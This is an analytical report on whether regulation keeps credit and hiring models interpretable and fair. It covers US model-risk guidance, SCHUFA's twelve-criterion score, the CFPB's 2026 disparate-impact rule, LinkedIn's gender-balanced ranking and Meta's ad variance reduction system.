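For almost thirty years, guidance to bank examiners favoured models that people could understand. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on credit scoring. Regulators judged whether an input met a legitimate business need by asking whether it had both a statistical link to repayment and an "understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness". A monotonicity constraint is one way to build an understandable relationship into a model.

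In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued broader guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The regulators expected banks to check that a model's design made sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, the 2011 guidance led banks to invest heavily in validation and documentation.

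Constraints make that kind of checking much easier. A model with 20 inputs, each divided into five levels, has about 95 trillion possible input combinations, far too many for a validator to test individually for reversals. If the model is monotonic, the validator can review the direction set for each input, confirm that the software enforced it, and know that no reversals exist. An unconstrained model requires a long search that could still miss one. Banks would want to save this work even without examiners, although examiners are part of the reason banks validate so thoroughly.

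On April 17, 2026, the agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance and replaced it with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also rescinded the 1997 guidance on credit scoring, so credit models no longer have a separate guidance document.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for very little explainability. Where examining a model's underlying theory is less practical, the guidance lists "interpretability measures" and benchmarking against other models as possible ways to check the design, so a bank could choose benchmarking. The guidance still treats complexity as a source of risk and expects more rigorous testing of complex models, so a readable model should continue to take less work to approve. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers ordinary credit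 models made of boosted trees.

The agencies also put less pressure on banks to follow the guidance. According to Orrick, it is now "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in assets; the previous threshold was $1 billion. The Federal Reserve says a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for ignoring the guidance, but examiners can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices caused by poor model management.

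Banks rarely publish the constraints in their credit models, so outsiders can't yet tell whether any have loosened them in the past eight months. Orrick advised banks to review their model inventories and internal policies and to consider lighter oversight of less important models, but it did not suggest removing constraints from credit models.

If the old guidance kept models constrained, banks with $1 billion to $30 billion in assets should be the first to loosen theirs. This may be a weak test, because many banks of that size had not adopted machine learning by 2021 and some rely on outside vendors for their models. The duty to give reasons also remains, because it comes from statutes that bank regulators cannot rescind.

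### Explanations in European law

Europe has moved in the other direction. On December 7, 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive in, for example, whether a bank grants a loan. Such scores then fall under the general ban on fully automated decisions in the EU's data protection regulation unless a narrow exception applies, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). Where an exception applies, people can still ask for a human review and contest the result.

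In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how a company used their data. It said that a complicated formula isn't enough, but that telling people how a change in their data would have changed the result might be. A monotonic model suits this kind of explanation because a change in the right direction never makes the result worse. The ruling doesn't require a constraint, though, because a lender could also run an unconstrained model on the original and changed data and report the difference.

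The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. It sets requirements for their documentation, data quality and human oversight, but does not require a particular type of model. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. They can therefore explain little of what European lenders did before 2026.

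### SCHUFA's readable score

SCHUFA has replaced a complicated scoring system with a score that people can add up by hand. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population of Germany. It used to calculate more than 50 scores, including six for particular industries, from roughly 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. The new score has twelve criteria and runs from 100 to 999 points. Someone with no record of payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. SCHUFA says consumers and companies now see the same score for the first time.

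SCHUFA's changes closely resemble the techniques in the previous section. heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, written before the launch, reports that SCHUFA chose inputs whose risk moves in one direction and removed most of the interactions between them. Under the old system, applying for a credit card with a new bank affected six inputs, including the number of cards and the age of the oldest one. When people asked how a new contract would change their score, SCHUFA could only say that it depended on the individual case. It wanted to reduce the six inputs to two or three. It kept logistic regression and rejected more complex AI models because they would be harder to explain.

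SCHUFA said the new score would be about as good as the old one at separating people who pay from those who don't, but gave no figure. Its head of decision strategies, Andre Muhle, told heise online that newer data alone would have improved the score significantly. Dropping inputs that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, cancelled out the gain. By his account, then, the simplification left the score less accurate than it could have been, though no less accurate than before.

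Public pressure on SCHUFA, which scores almost every adult in the country, seems at least as important as any specific legal duty in explaining why it accepted this. The court ruling doesn't fully explain the decision, because the project began in 2022, more than a year before the judgment. The case had been before the court since 2021, though, so SCHUFA may have seen the result coming. Its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, referred to criticism from politicians and said that demand for scores had not fallen after the ruling.

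Demand from lenders explains even less. Heise online reported that Birkholz had hoped to launch by the end of 2024 and expected banks and other customers to need another two to three years to switch. Consumers got the new score only in 2026. After the launch, SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reported that about 25% of the companies that had used the industry scores were using the new one, but only eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest customers were. SCHUFA expected those figures to reach 50% of the companies and 25 of the largest customers by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before they switch, so slow uptake isn't proof that they dislike the score. But SCHUFA plans to retire the six industry scores after 2028, and many lenders will then have the simpler model because their supplier chose it.

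Banks may not have to rely on SCHUFA's twelve-criterion score. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary on reporting by two German news organisations, they can also buy a separate mortgage score with different inputs and weights. SCHUFA plans more specialised scores, and business customers can buy summary data drawn from up to 40 further characteristics. The commentary accepts that a bank should not judge a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA has rejected the charge that it lacks transparency, as *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports. If banks come to make most of their decisions with the extra products, the twelve-criterion score will have survived only in diluted form.

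Being able to read their score has not satisfied everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations, collects complaints from March to May 2026. One man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts objected to his score of 695. Others had lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper provider, and a 22-year-old felt punished for being young. Advisers picked out these striking cases, so we can't infer from them how common such problems are. But they suggest that a simple model can make its least popular rules more visible, which a company might consider a drawback of transparency.

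After the new score was introduced, the Bundestag passed a new section 37a of the German data protection act on April 17, 2026, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). US regulators happened to relax their guidance on the same day. The text in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), which took effect on November 20, requires anyone who produces a score to disclose, on request, the personal data and criteria behind it and the weights of the most influential ones. A lender could probably meet this duty with a complex model and a good explanation method, but it is much easier with a table of twelve rows of points.

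The section also bans some inputs, including age, sex, home address and payments into and out of a bank account. Bitkom (2026), the German technology industry association, objected that the bans on address and account data would endanger established fraud prevention methods. The bans could also reduce accuracy more than a monotonicity constraint does, because a constraint only limits how a model uses an input. Courts are still deciding how much SCHUFA has to explain. On October 21, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about SCHUFA's disclosures back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

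### How much is due to law?

Investors may also lead US lenders to constrain their models. Many lenders sell their loans or borrow against them, and a buyer may prefer a model that behaves predictably when the economy changes. There is little evidence for this. FinRegLab reports only that investors may limit what nonbanks do to protect their returns, and private equity investors were encouraging the same companies to adopt new technology.

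Habit probably matters more, especially for scorecards. FinRegLab estimates that lenders use scores from outside companies such as FICO in more than 90% of US mortgages, credit cards and car loans. Some lenders set a minimum score, and others feed the score into their own model. Investors use the same scores to monitor loans they have bought. A lender that abandoned the scores would have to persuade its partners as well as its own staff, which could keep an old type of model in use long after a better one was available.

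Monotonicity constraints seem to have survived mainly because they reduce accuracy so little. Koklev measured losses of about 0.1 to 0.2% of AUC on the two largest consumer datasets, which a lender can easily justify to avoid one dispute over a notice or a few weeks of extra validation. The same legal pressure might not be enough if the loss were ten times larger. Intuit would have had a good reason to keep the constraints even without a legal one, because they made its model more accurate. It lent to small businesses, where the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice rules don't apply and some details of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's rules differ.

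## What keeps fairness testing alive in lending?

A monotonicity constraint saves a lender some work by making refusals easier to explain and the model easier to check. A model with a smaller gap between racial groups offers fewer such benefits, so its continued use depends more on outside pressure. At large US lenders, that pressure has come mainly from routine government examinations. These examinations seem to have made fairness testing standard practice, but many lenders still refuse to give up any accuracy when a test finds a problem. The federal government has withdrawn most of the pressure since 2025, and there is little public evidence yet of how lenders have responded.

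### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A lender does this if it gives men extra points, or if it puts ZIP codes in its model to avoid Black neighbourhoods. Disparate impact means that a policy disadvantages a protected group more than others, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. Suppose a bank refuses to make mortgages under $60,000 because small loans earn too little to cover the paperwork. If Black applicants tend to buy cheaper homes, the bank will refuse a larger share of them.

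Until July 2026, the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act could prohibit such a policy. The old wording appears in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted it. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group had to meet a legitimate business need. Even then, it could break the law if the lender could "reasonably" have met that need "as well" in a way that affected the group less. For the bank in the example, this less discriminatory alternative might have been a small fee to cover the paperwork.

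The alternative to a credit model is usually another model. To look for one, a lender needs to know its applicants' race, which it usually doesn't know outside mortgage lending. Most lenders therefore estimate race from surnames and addresses. Black and colleagues report that this became the industry standard after the CFPB published a paper on the method. The estimates can be wrong about an individual but are useful for comparing large groups.

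The adverse impact ratio, a common measure of the gap, divides the approval rate of a protected group by that of a reference group, so equal rates give a ratio of 1. If a lender approves 44% of Black applicants and 64% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.69.

### Searching for a fairer model

Many lenders start by reviewing a model's inputs one at a time. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists. They ban red inputs, investigate yellow ones, and allow green ones because these have a clear and defensible connection to credit. Lenders then usually test for disparate impact in models that decide approvals or prices, and look for an alternative if the gap is too large.

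Most of the people interviewed described a method called drop-one. The lender removes one input, retrains the model, and checks whether the gap has narrowed without too much loss of accuracy. It then puts the input back and removes the next one. This is manageable for a scorecard with 20 inputs, and may identify the one that causes most of the gap. In a model with 1,000 inputs, removing the number of credit cards might change almost nothing, because dozens of other inputs contain much the same information. One engineer said drop-one no longer works, but it was the main or only method many interviewees mentioned.

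A larger search relies on the fact that many models can be about equally accurate. The lender varies the inputs, the data preparation and the algorithm's settings, trains thousands of candidates, and compares their gaps between groups. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, call this a vertical search when all the candidates belong to one family, such as boosted trees. They suggest also comparing different families, which they consider a way to find a fairer model with fewer resources.

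A hypothetical lender has 8,000 white applicants and 2,000 Black applicants, and it approves the 6,000 with the best scores whichever model it uses. Its search produces these results:

| Model | AUC | Loss of AUC | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | none | 64% | 44% | 0.69 |
| Original with one input dropped | 0.797 | 0.4% | 63.5% | 46% | 0.72 |
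| Candidate A | 0.800 | none | 63% | 48% | 0.76 |
| Candidate B | 0.793 | 0.9% | 62% | 52% | 0.84 |
| Candidate C | 0.786 | 1.8% | 61% | 56% | 0.92 |
| Candidate D | 0.776 | 3.0% | 60.5% | 58% | 0.96 |

A lender that accepts no loss of AUC should choose model A. If it accepts a 1% loss, it should choose B, and if it accepts 2%, it should choose C. Dropping one input works badly here, because the resulting model is both less fair and less accurate than A.

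The tolerance matters a great deal. A approves 80 more Black applicants than the original, and C approves 240 more. Because the lender makes a fixed number of loans, C also refuses 240 more white applicants. The lender could avoid those refusals by making more loans, but it would have to accept riskier borrowers.

C will probably also lose the lender some money. If 5.0% of borrowers default under the original model and 5.2% under C, there will be 12 more defaults. At a loss of $8,000 each, that comes to $96,000 a year, or $16 a loan.

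The search can also make the chosen model look fairer than it is, because among thousands of candidates, a few will have a small gap on the test data by luck. The lender should therefore check its choice on applicants it did not use in the search.

### Inside the fair-lending teams

The best evidence on how lenders use these methods comes from Black and colleagues, who contacted more than 100 people and interviewed 35. The interviewees were, by main role, eleven engineers, ten vendors or other outsiders, seven lawyers and seven regulators. Everyone who worked at an institution subject to fair-lending law said the institution had a unit responsible for complying with that law, and nearly all of them believed they had to test their models.

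Few interviewees thought lenders would test for fairness without legal pressure. One lawyer said the institution wouldn't even review its models if it weren't for the legal risk. Another interviewee had not seen regular testing in insurance and thought insurers would do it only if forced.

These institutions worried more about examinations than lawsuits, partly because examinations happened so often. Examinations also influenced what the teams tested. The law protects many characteristics, including age, religion and national origin, but one engineer said lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

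Lawsuits and enforcement actions still helped. A lawyer described a fair-lending team that used news of each settlement to argue internally for higher standards. Examinations are also a stronger threat if an unresolved problem can lead to a penalty, so the interviews aren't enough to fully separate the effect of supervision from that of liability.

Regulators never told lenders exactly how to test, and practices varied widely. Some lenders trained thousands of candidate models, but a lawyer at another institution saw little value in testing a model that used ordinary credit data, because it wasn't clear what the institution would change in response.

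Lenders kept using drop-one partly because many feared that using data on race to build a model, even a fairer one, could count as disparate treatment. They kept such data away from their model builders for the same reason. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law. One institution gave its model builders an automatic bias test but limited how often they could run it, because its lawyer worried that someone who tried 150 versions of a model could use the results to bring race into it indirectly.

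The interviews included no small lenders, and the researchers looked for people with experience of testing for discrimination, partly through their own contacts and referrals. A lender with no testing programme was unlikely to have such a person, which partly explains why every institution in the interviews had a team. The CFPB estimates that the regulation covers about 12,000 banks and credit unions and 482,000 other creditors, and nobody knows how many of them test their models.

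Interviewees may also have described their work too favourably, or given regulators too much credit because the threat of an examination was their best argument inside the company. Self-promotion seems the smaller worry, since many of their comments were unflattering. But even honest interviewees can only say what they think motivated their employer, not what it would have done without examinations.

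### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

No regulator told lenders how much performance to sacrifice for a smaller gap. Staff responsible for a model's accuracy debated the tradeoff with staff responsible for fair lending, and the business side made the final decision. One lawyer thought regulators did not expect lenders to make unprofitable decisions. Several of the people Black and colleagues interviewed wanted an official number, and one called the issue "the source of half of my misery in life".

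Some model builders would accept almost no loss of accuracy. One interviewee gave the example of a model with a KS of 0.50, whose builders considered alternatives with 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40 all unviable. The more flexible lenders would have tolerated the best alternative's 2% loss. Another interviewee had often heard model builders argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful.

A lender can't measure AUC to anywhere near a millionth. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) trained a credit model on almost 80,000 loans, and the 95% interval for its AUC still ran from 0.662 to 0.669. Comparing two models on the same loans can reveal a smaller difference, as in Koklev's tests of monotonicity constraints, but not one as small as a millionth.

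Some interviewees complained that lenders were less strict about other losses of accuracy. One asked why a lender that lets an ageing model get 2.5 or 5% worse before retraining it can't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who says that small losses are intolerable. But the two losses add up, because a model that starts 2% behind will also get worse with age. A lender can therefore consistently accept the loss from ageing and still want to avoid the loss from reducing a disparity.

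The best-known dispute over this question involved Upstart, an online lender whose model had grown to more than 1,000 inputs. In 2020 a consumer group accused it of charging graduates of a historically Black university more for loans. Upstart then agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitor the fairness of its lending. The two could not agree on how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up for a less discriminatory model, and because the arrangement was voluntary, nobody could impose an answer. The question was still unresolved when the monitor issued its final report in March 2024.

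The old regulation's wording supported two readings. A lender could cite "as well" to argue that an alternative with any measurable loss fails the test, while a critic could cite "reasonably" and ask whether the loss is large enough to matter to the business. In the earlier example, the first reading leads to candidate A, while the second could lead to C if $16 a loan is a small part of the lender's profit. A dollar figure would therefore be more useful in this argument than a percentage of AUC.

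### What a model loses by ignoring race and sex

The ban on disparate treatment also reduces accuracy. Race and sex may help predict default even after a model accounts for income, debts and payment history, but US lenders can't use them. Coots and colleagues estimated the loss with data from a large online lending platform whose decisions are fully automated. The data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and included every input to the platform's own model.

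Adding estimates of race and gender to their version of the model raised its AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, a relative gain of 0.3%. The intervals around the two figures overlap almost completely. By this measure, the ban hardly reduces accuracy.

The model's errors differed between groups, though. Suppose that among equal numbers of men and women with identical credit files, 12% of the men and 8% of the women default. A model that doesn't use sex as an input will predict 10% for everyone. A lender that bases interest rates on this prediction will charge the women too much and the men too little. Leaving out sex can have little effect on AUC, because most of the ranking depends on the credit files.

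The researchers found this pattern on the platform. Their version of the model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. The table shows what the platform earned on its loans, and how approvals and average interest rates would change if the model had race and gender as inputs.

| Borrowers | Annual return on loans | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
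|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | about none |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3 to 8.8% | +1 point | about none |

If a lender prices risk accurately, it should earn about the same on every group. The lower returns on loans to men and Black borrowers suggest that these groups got relatively cheap credit for their risk. Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that should have raised returns on loans to men and Black borrowers. The gap also remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, so it doesn't seem to come from men and Black borrowers being better at shopping around.

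The evidence comes from one company, which did not share its risk scores. The researchers also had to rely on estimates of race and gender. Their test covers only loan pricing, so a lender that rejected qualified Black applicants at random but priced its loans fairly would pass.

The audit makes it hard to choose a single measure of fairness, because different measures would favour different models. A search based on the adverse impact ratio would favour models that approve more Black applicants, while a search for equal returns would, on this platform, approve fewer of them and charge them more. One institution in the interviews used something close to the equal-returns approach. It compared the default rates its model predicted for each group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the difference.

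Lenders still leave race and sex out of credit models entirely, but they often do only a weaker version of the search for less discriminatory models. The rules probably explain much of the difference. An examiner can see whether race is an input, but has to judge whether a search was thorough and whether a 1% loss was too much. The very small loss in AUC must help too.

### The CFPB's new reading of the law

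Under the rule the CFPB published on April 22, 2026, a neutral practice violates the regulation only if the lender designs or applies it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most from opponents, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

The CFPB's main argument rests on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on a phrase that makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. That phrase concerns the result of an action, whatever the motive, and the credit law contains nothing like it. The Federal Reserve wrote disparate impact into the credit regulation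 in 1977 based on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB considers a poor substitute for the text of the law.

The CFPB also argues that the old rule encouraged the behaviour the law was meant to prevent. A lender worried about disparate impact has to examine how its policies affect each race and may change them as a result, which the CFPB thinks raises constitutional problems. Some opponents replied that credit isn't a contest for a fixed number of places, so helping one group needn't harm another. That is true of a lender that can expand, but less so of the lender in the example, which has 6,000 loans to make.

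Critics have a good reply to the argument about wording. In the same 2015 decision, the Supreme Court held that disparate impact also applies to the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans and related transactions. That part prohibits discrimination in much the same terms as the credit law and doesn't mention results either. The CFPB answers that this part exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if neutral factors could never break the law. It says the credit law's exemptions protect only lenders that openly consider something like age or marital status.

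Opponents cited the credit law's requirement that courts setting punitive damages consider how far a violation was intentional, which seems to assume that some violations are unintentional. The bureau responded that the provision may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. Opponents also noted that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The bureau counts two federal appeals courts that have found that the law covers disparate impact and two more that have assumed so, but says that none of them analysed the text closely.

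The text alone doesn't seem to settle the question. The CFPB is right that the credit law lacks the phrase that mattered most in 2015, but its explanation of why the home-loan provision doesn't need such a phrase is less convincing.

A court may soon decide on the rule. Before two organisations filed suit in October, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs had challenged it on May 27. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the May plaintiffs accuse the bureau of misreading what Congress intended. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fairness testing to lenders, and the plaintiffs' lawyers include Relman Colfax, Upstart's former monitor.

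According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), these plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027. The publication expects the loser to appeal and thinks the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

### What still applies

The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and the CFPB can't change how the Supreme Court has interpreted it, but federal agencies can choose not to enforce it. A 2025 executive order directs them to stop using disparate impact in every field as far as possible, which leaves more of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and states.

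Several states have their own laws against discrimination in lending. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. It also objected that one of the inputs, the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed to test its models.

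A settlement of this size gives a lender only a modest reason to accept a less accurate model. In the earlier example, candidate C cost $96,000 a year, so it would pay for itself only if it cut the yearly chance of a $2.5 million settlement by about four percentage points. Legal fees and bad publicity would lower that threshold. A lender with customers in many states might face that much risk, but one operating mostly where nobody enforces such laws would not.

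Testing is easier to justify than switching to a less accurate model. Massachusetts objected partly to the absence of tests, so a lender can probably reduce its legal risk by testing and keeping good records, even if it never replaces a model. State enforcement could thus preserve testing without making lenders give up any accuracy.

### What lenders have done since

The two sides in the lawsuit agree that lenders will probably test less. The CFPB predicted that lenders would save time and money on testing and auditing their models, but it had no data to estimate how much. BLDS and SolasAI joined the suit because they expect less demand for their services, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*. Both sides had an interest in predicting this, because the bureau had to show that its rule had benefits and the companies had to show that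 it would harm them. Neither has yet published figures showing that testing has fallen.

American Banker predicted that many lenders would keep their compliance programmes, and two comments on the proposal fit that prediction. One anonymous commenter expected banks to barely change how they organise their fair-lending programmes, because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them. Some lenders' representatives supported the new rule but wanted lenders to be allowed to keep measuring how their policies affect different groups.

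July 2026, when the rule took effect, is a poor starting point for measuring its effect because regulators had already cut back their examinations. The CFPB had announced in a memo that it would stop examining lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. Black and colleagues point out that this essentially ended its reviews of disparate impact. In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact at national banks. A lender that tested for fairness because of these examinations could have cut back its testing a year before the rule took effect, and a before-and-after comparison would miss that change.

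Besides removing a pressure to test, the government may have given lenders a reason not to. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check for disparities. It declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Elsewhere in the rule, the CFPB warns that changing policies to balance outcomes can mean treating people differently because of race. A cautious lawyer might now see a fairness test as a legal risk, particularly if it leads the lender to change its model. If lenders do stop testing, this new fear may be part of the reason, along with the loss of examinations.

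Lenders will probably stop accepting losses in accuracy before they stop testing and reporting. Tests and reports cost little and still provide some protection in court, while a less accurate model costs money every year. Many lenders insisted on equal performance even when examiners were checking their work, so they would have little to change. Most of the change would come from the smaller number that trained thousands of candidate models and accepted a loss of 1 or 2%.

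Comparing a bank's mortgage and credit card models could help show whether federal law keeps fairness testing alive. Most of the federal pressure on the card models is gone, but the bank still faces disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act for its mortgages. If it keeps searching for fairer mortgage models but stops for cards, the Act is probably the reason. If it continues with both, the reason could be habit, state law or the expectation of a future crackdown. An outsider would need the bank's internal records to make this comparison, and a lawsuit may be the only way to get them.

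## Do fairness constraints survive where there are lawsuits but few inspections?

Outside lending, few US companies face routine inspections of their models for discrimination, so most of the legal pressure comes from lawsuits. LinkedIn adopted a fairness constraint that seemed to sacrifice almost nothing. Meta adopted one that sacrificed more to settle a federal lawsuit, and the available evidence suggests that it applied the constraint strictly only to the ads the settlement covered. Where the law set no numerical target, companies' visible response was often to produce paperwork or to withdraw a score without correcting it.

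### LinkedIn's re-ranked search results

Recruiters pay LinkedIn to search its members for job candidates. A model scores everyone who meets the search criteria by how likely they are to lead to a hire, and LinkedIn used to list them mainly in order of score. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company began requiring men and women to appear near the top in about the same proportions as among everyone who met the criteria.

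The algorithm fills the list from the top. At each position, it multiplies the position number by each group's share of the qualified candidates. Rounding the result down gives the minimum number of people from that group who should appear by that point, and rounding it up gives the maximum. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm picks that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the best remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

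Suppose 60% of the qualified candidates are men and 40% are women:

| Position | Order by score | Re-ranked order | Minimum number of women so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 | 0 |
| 3 | Man, 0.91 | Woman, 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | Woman, 0.90 | Man, 0.91 | 1 |
| 5 | Man, 0.88 | Woman, 0.86 | 2 |

Forty percent of three is 1.2, so the top three must include at least one woman, and the highest-scoring woman moves up one place. The top five must include two, so a woman with a score of 0.86 replaces a man with 0.88. The average score of the top five falls only from 0.914 to 0.910 because the candidates near the top have such similar scores. If the second woman had scored 0.60, the average would have fallen much more.

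LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing the new order to a random half. The share of searches that met the minimum for both sexes at every position rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 results, the more under-represented sex went from getting about 77% of its expected places on average to about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1%, which could easily be chance.

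Those two measures show that recruiters were about as willing as before to contact the candidates they saw. They don't show how many candidates were hired or how well they did the job, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. But the result was good enough for LinkedIn to extend the new ranking to all users of the product worldwide.

Geyik and colleagues say LinkedIn adopted the algorithm because the company wanted to create economic opportunity for everyone and because customers were keen to find diverse candidates. Neither reason is a legal one. The algorithm also works on the finished list, so engineers could add it easily without retraining the model.

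LinkedIn's algorithm would be just as easy to remove. There is little public evidence on whether the company still uses it, and nobody required the company to report on it. The algorithm also uses each candidate's gender directly, which many of the fair-lending lawyers in the previous section would have considered too risky. A company that adopted it to please customers might drop it if it became a legal or political problem.

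### How Meta's system changes who sees an ad

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Meta uses models to select which members of that audience see the ad. People who seem likely to respond are more likely to be selected, so an ad aimed at everyone can still go mostly to one group. In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over its housing ads. A court approved a settlement six days later.

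Meta had to pay $115,054, the largest penalty then available under the Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. That is far too little to influence how a company of Meta's size designs its products. The more important part of the settlement required Meta to build a variance reduction system (VRS) and meet numerical targets with it.

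Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how VRS works. The eligible audience is everybody who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each group's share of all the ads this audience saw, and compares it with the group's share of the times Meta showed the housing ad, known as impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

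variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience's impressions − share of this ad's impressions|

If men make up 45% of the eligible audience by this measure but get 30% of the housing ad's impressions, then women make up 55% and get 70%. Both differences are 15 points, so the variance is 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

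It does this by changing the ad's bid. Whenever Meta can show somebody an ad, it holds an automatic auction, which the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

Suppose a housing ad bids $5 for a click, has a quality score of 0.010, and competes with an ad with a total value of 0.060. Meta estimates that a certain woman has a 1.2% chance of clicking on the housing ad, so its value is 0.070 and she sees it. It estimates a 0.8% chance for a certain man, so the value is 0.050 and he doesn't. Raising the bid by 30% for the man would increase the value to 0.062, and he would see the ad too. Cutting the bid by 20% for the woman instead would reduce the value to 0.058, and neither would see it.

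Both changes reduce the variance, but only the first helps anybody. Critics call the second "levelling down", and the settlement does not prohibit it.

The model that chooses between raising and lowering the bid uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the ad's variance to predict which change will help. It doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. To measure the variance, Meta uses the sex people report and estimates race much as lenders do.

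### Meeting the settlement's targets

The settlement let the two sides negotiate the targets, which became stricter during 2023. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) lists the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the settlement's outside reviewer, gives the results for January to April 2024. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

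| Limit on variance | Required by April 2023 | Required by December 2023 | Result in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta also had to meet slightly lower targets for all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. For race, 81.4% of these ads were within the 10% limit, and the target was 80.1%. Such narrow margins suggest that Meta did about as much as it had to, although the negotiators may have set the targets close to what the system could achieve.

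Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same figures. This shows that Meta's arithmetic was correct, but not that the totals were right.

The review was still useful. While investigating the results of Guidehouse's tests on artificial data, Meta found a fault that had made some of its audience samples too small, and it introduced a fix in January 2024. Nobody would have had a reason to look for that fault if the settlement had only required a payment.

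Imana and colleagues tested VRS independently by buying ads like any other customer. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like hair products, golf and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as housing so that VRS would apply to it. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20.

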